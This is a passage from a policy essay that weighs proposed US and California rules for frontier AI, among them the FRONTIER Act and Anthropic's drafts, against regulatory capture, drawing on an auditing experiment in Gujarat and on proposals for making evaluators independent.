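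Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Evaluators would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it before officials read it. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, emphasises that evaluators would have to be independent of the companies they assess. But the bill protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits, and it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the licensed evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

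The FRONTIER Act would give officials more power to suspend models than Anthropic favors. A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days. The developer could get a hearing at the Commerce Department within weeks, but courts could review the provisional order only after a final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. Willful violations could bring ten years in prison.

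Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought Anthropic's alternative set an absurdly high bar. Commerce would have to show why nothing else could prevent an imminent catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer. Calvin concluded that the law would leave people less protected than they are now. If the law passed and Calvin is right, it would be a case of what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture. Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar can't be so high that officials never use that power.

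Anthropic had recently experienced such abuse, or at least a government that acted without giving reasons. The Pentagon had banned the company in February, and the June order had taken two of its models offline for almost three weeks. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he dislikes. Requiring a judge's approval protects Anthropic and also protects the public from a government that would reward loyal developers and suspend the others. A short emergency order that expired unless a judge extended it would offer much of the same protection.

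The FRONTIER Act has its own provisions that suit industry. The Commerce official in charge could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If more efficient training put dangerous models below the computing threshold, only Congress could bring them under the law. The evaluators' benchmark is also generous. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could make its case by promising very large benefits. Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

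Both texts would override state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill grew out of a larger House draft whose override of state laws on building AI models would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act's override had no end date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the larger draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping override. Trahan's November outline meets much of that objection because it would keep state laws that protect people better.

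Anthropic had said in June that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, thought the draft failed that test. He considered it weaker than Anthropic's June proposals and, in places, weaker than existing state law. Cimino said the company would revise the language to give states a clearer role, for example in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a developer can shut a model down.

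### The letter to California

Anthropic had made quite different proposals to California's governor, Gavin Newsom (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The company wanted evaluators to report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, internal use or further development. Large developers would publish risk reports at least every six months. Outside auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly.

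The letter became public on 27 October, after heavy criticism of the federal draft, but Anthropic had dated it 15 October, the day before Politico reported on the draft, so it was not a concession to the critics. If Calvin read the draft correctly, the company was asking California for a power to suspend models, a power that its federal bill would have taken away.

The two positions are consistent if Anthropic wanted states to act only until Congress did. CNA quotes the company as writing in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." That would explain why Anthropic asked California for a power the federal draft gave only to Commerce, but not why developers should pay evaluators through a public fund in California but directly under federal law.

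Anthropic's draft has not changed any law, so it can't yet be a case of capture. The company did show intent and act on it, by writing the text and giving it to the offices working on the subject. It would be capture only if Congress passed something close to the draft, and chose it over a stronger bill because of the company's efforts. If Congress instead kept licensing and used the parts of the draft that Bullock liked, Anthropic's help would have improved the law.

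### Why large developers support audits

Sam Liccardo, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, told a conference that both the large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside auditing, Saxena reports. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales that pleased both churches and illegal sellers.

One explanation is that the companies are worried about what they are building. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for AI to face binding rules, as cars, aircraft and medicines do. Anthropic's proposals included fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. The company cited its Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.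 The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that in 2025 the company also backed California's SB 53, which aims to spare smaller providers. A company that mainly wanted to burden small competitors would have little reason to support exempting them.

The other explanation is that audits hurt rivals more. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Those models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Their developers can't switch off the copies or monitor their use, so they would find it much harder to follow a law that assumes they can do both.

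Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million audit costs a developer with $40 billion of revenue 0.05% of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit from companies with as little as $50 million of revenue over three years, if they had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. At $20 million a year, audits would cost a company with the minimum revenue $60 million over three years, which is more than its revenue but at most 6% of its AI spending. The bill also reserves its most demanding assessments for developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, which makes it unlikely that the bill is meant to burden small rivals.

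Both explanations may be true of the same company, and a rule that burdens rivals more can still be right if their models are as dangerous. A better test of sincerity is whether a developer supports powers that officials could use against it. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI, in its recommendations to California, backed shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but left out court orders to block a model. Anthropic supported court orders but resisted letting the Commerce Secretary act alone. Both companies had already committed to bringing in outside evaluators, so a legal duty to do so would be a relatively small burden for them.

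### When clients choose their auditors

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both let developers choose and pay their evaluators. The best experimental evidence on such arrangements comes from Gujarat, where large polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which the plant picked its auditor and paid the fee. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

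- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- other technicians re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of readings broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but technicians who made their own measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean. The plants also polluted less, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

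Some auditors worked under both systems during the same months, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. The false reports therefore came from the arrangement, not from a shortage of honest or competent auditors. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because most plants got all of them together.

A ban on result-linked pay, the safeguard in both American texts, would not have solved Gujarat's problem. Even without a bonus, an auditor has a reason to report favourably if the client will otherwise hire someone else next year. With only a few frontier developers, losing one client could cost an evaluator a quarter of its income.

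Random assignment would be harder in AI. A regulator might have only four or five qualified evaluators, some of them with recent contracts with the developer. Rechecking is also harder, because a second evaluator can't measure whether a company's managers respond well to risk. But evaluators can repeat many tests of a model if the developer keeps the exact version. If one evaluator falsified five of 50 test results, another who repeated ten of the tests at random would have a 69% chance of catching at least one.

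### Remedies for frontier AI

California's new registry of AI auditors, created by AB 1405, helps the public find out who assesses a developer and gives officials somewhere to record complaints. But if the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, it will still have a reason to prefer a lenient one. The state-run fund in Anthropic's letter would end direct payment. Letting officials choose the auditor, possibly from the same registry, would do more to reduce the incentive for leniency.

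In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed having a public-interest group watch both the company and the regulator. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. If the regulator made too generous a deal, the group could object or sue. Other groups could compete for the role, so winning over one group would not protect a company for long.

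If such a group had been included in the discussions in May, the White House would have had to hear the case for a 90-day period as well as the case against it. The main obstacle is access to information, since some test results would help people build weapons. A few members of the group could read these under the same security rules as evaluators. Independence is also difficult because money for AI safety work, too, is concentrated. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has funded many safety organisations and led an early round of investment in Anthropic. A group that depends on one donor may need the same conflict-of-interest rules as an auditor.

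Capture is easier to detect when regulators publish their reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to publish each final order suspending a model, with the facts behind it. It would not require reasons for decisions to leave a dangerous model on the market, where industry pressure would usually show. If Commerce also had to publish its answer whenever an evaluator reported an imminent risk, outsiders could see whether it had ignored the warning and compare how it treated companies with good and bad relations with the White House.

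Limiting officials' moves to industry is the most direct answer to the promise of future work, but it can leave a regulator without experts. Suppose an official earns $200,000 a year and could earn $900,000 at a developer. A two-year ban on joining the companies she oversees would cost her up to $1.4 million if she found no better-paid job, and many good candidates would refuse the post. Compensating such officials for half the loss would cost the public $700,000 each, which is little compared with what a developer could save through one lenient decision. A narrower rule would let former officials work for a developer as engineers but bar them from dealing with their old agency. This would protect the agency's decisions while putting off fewer recruits.
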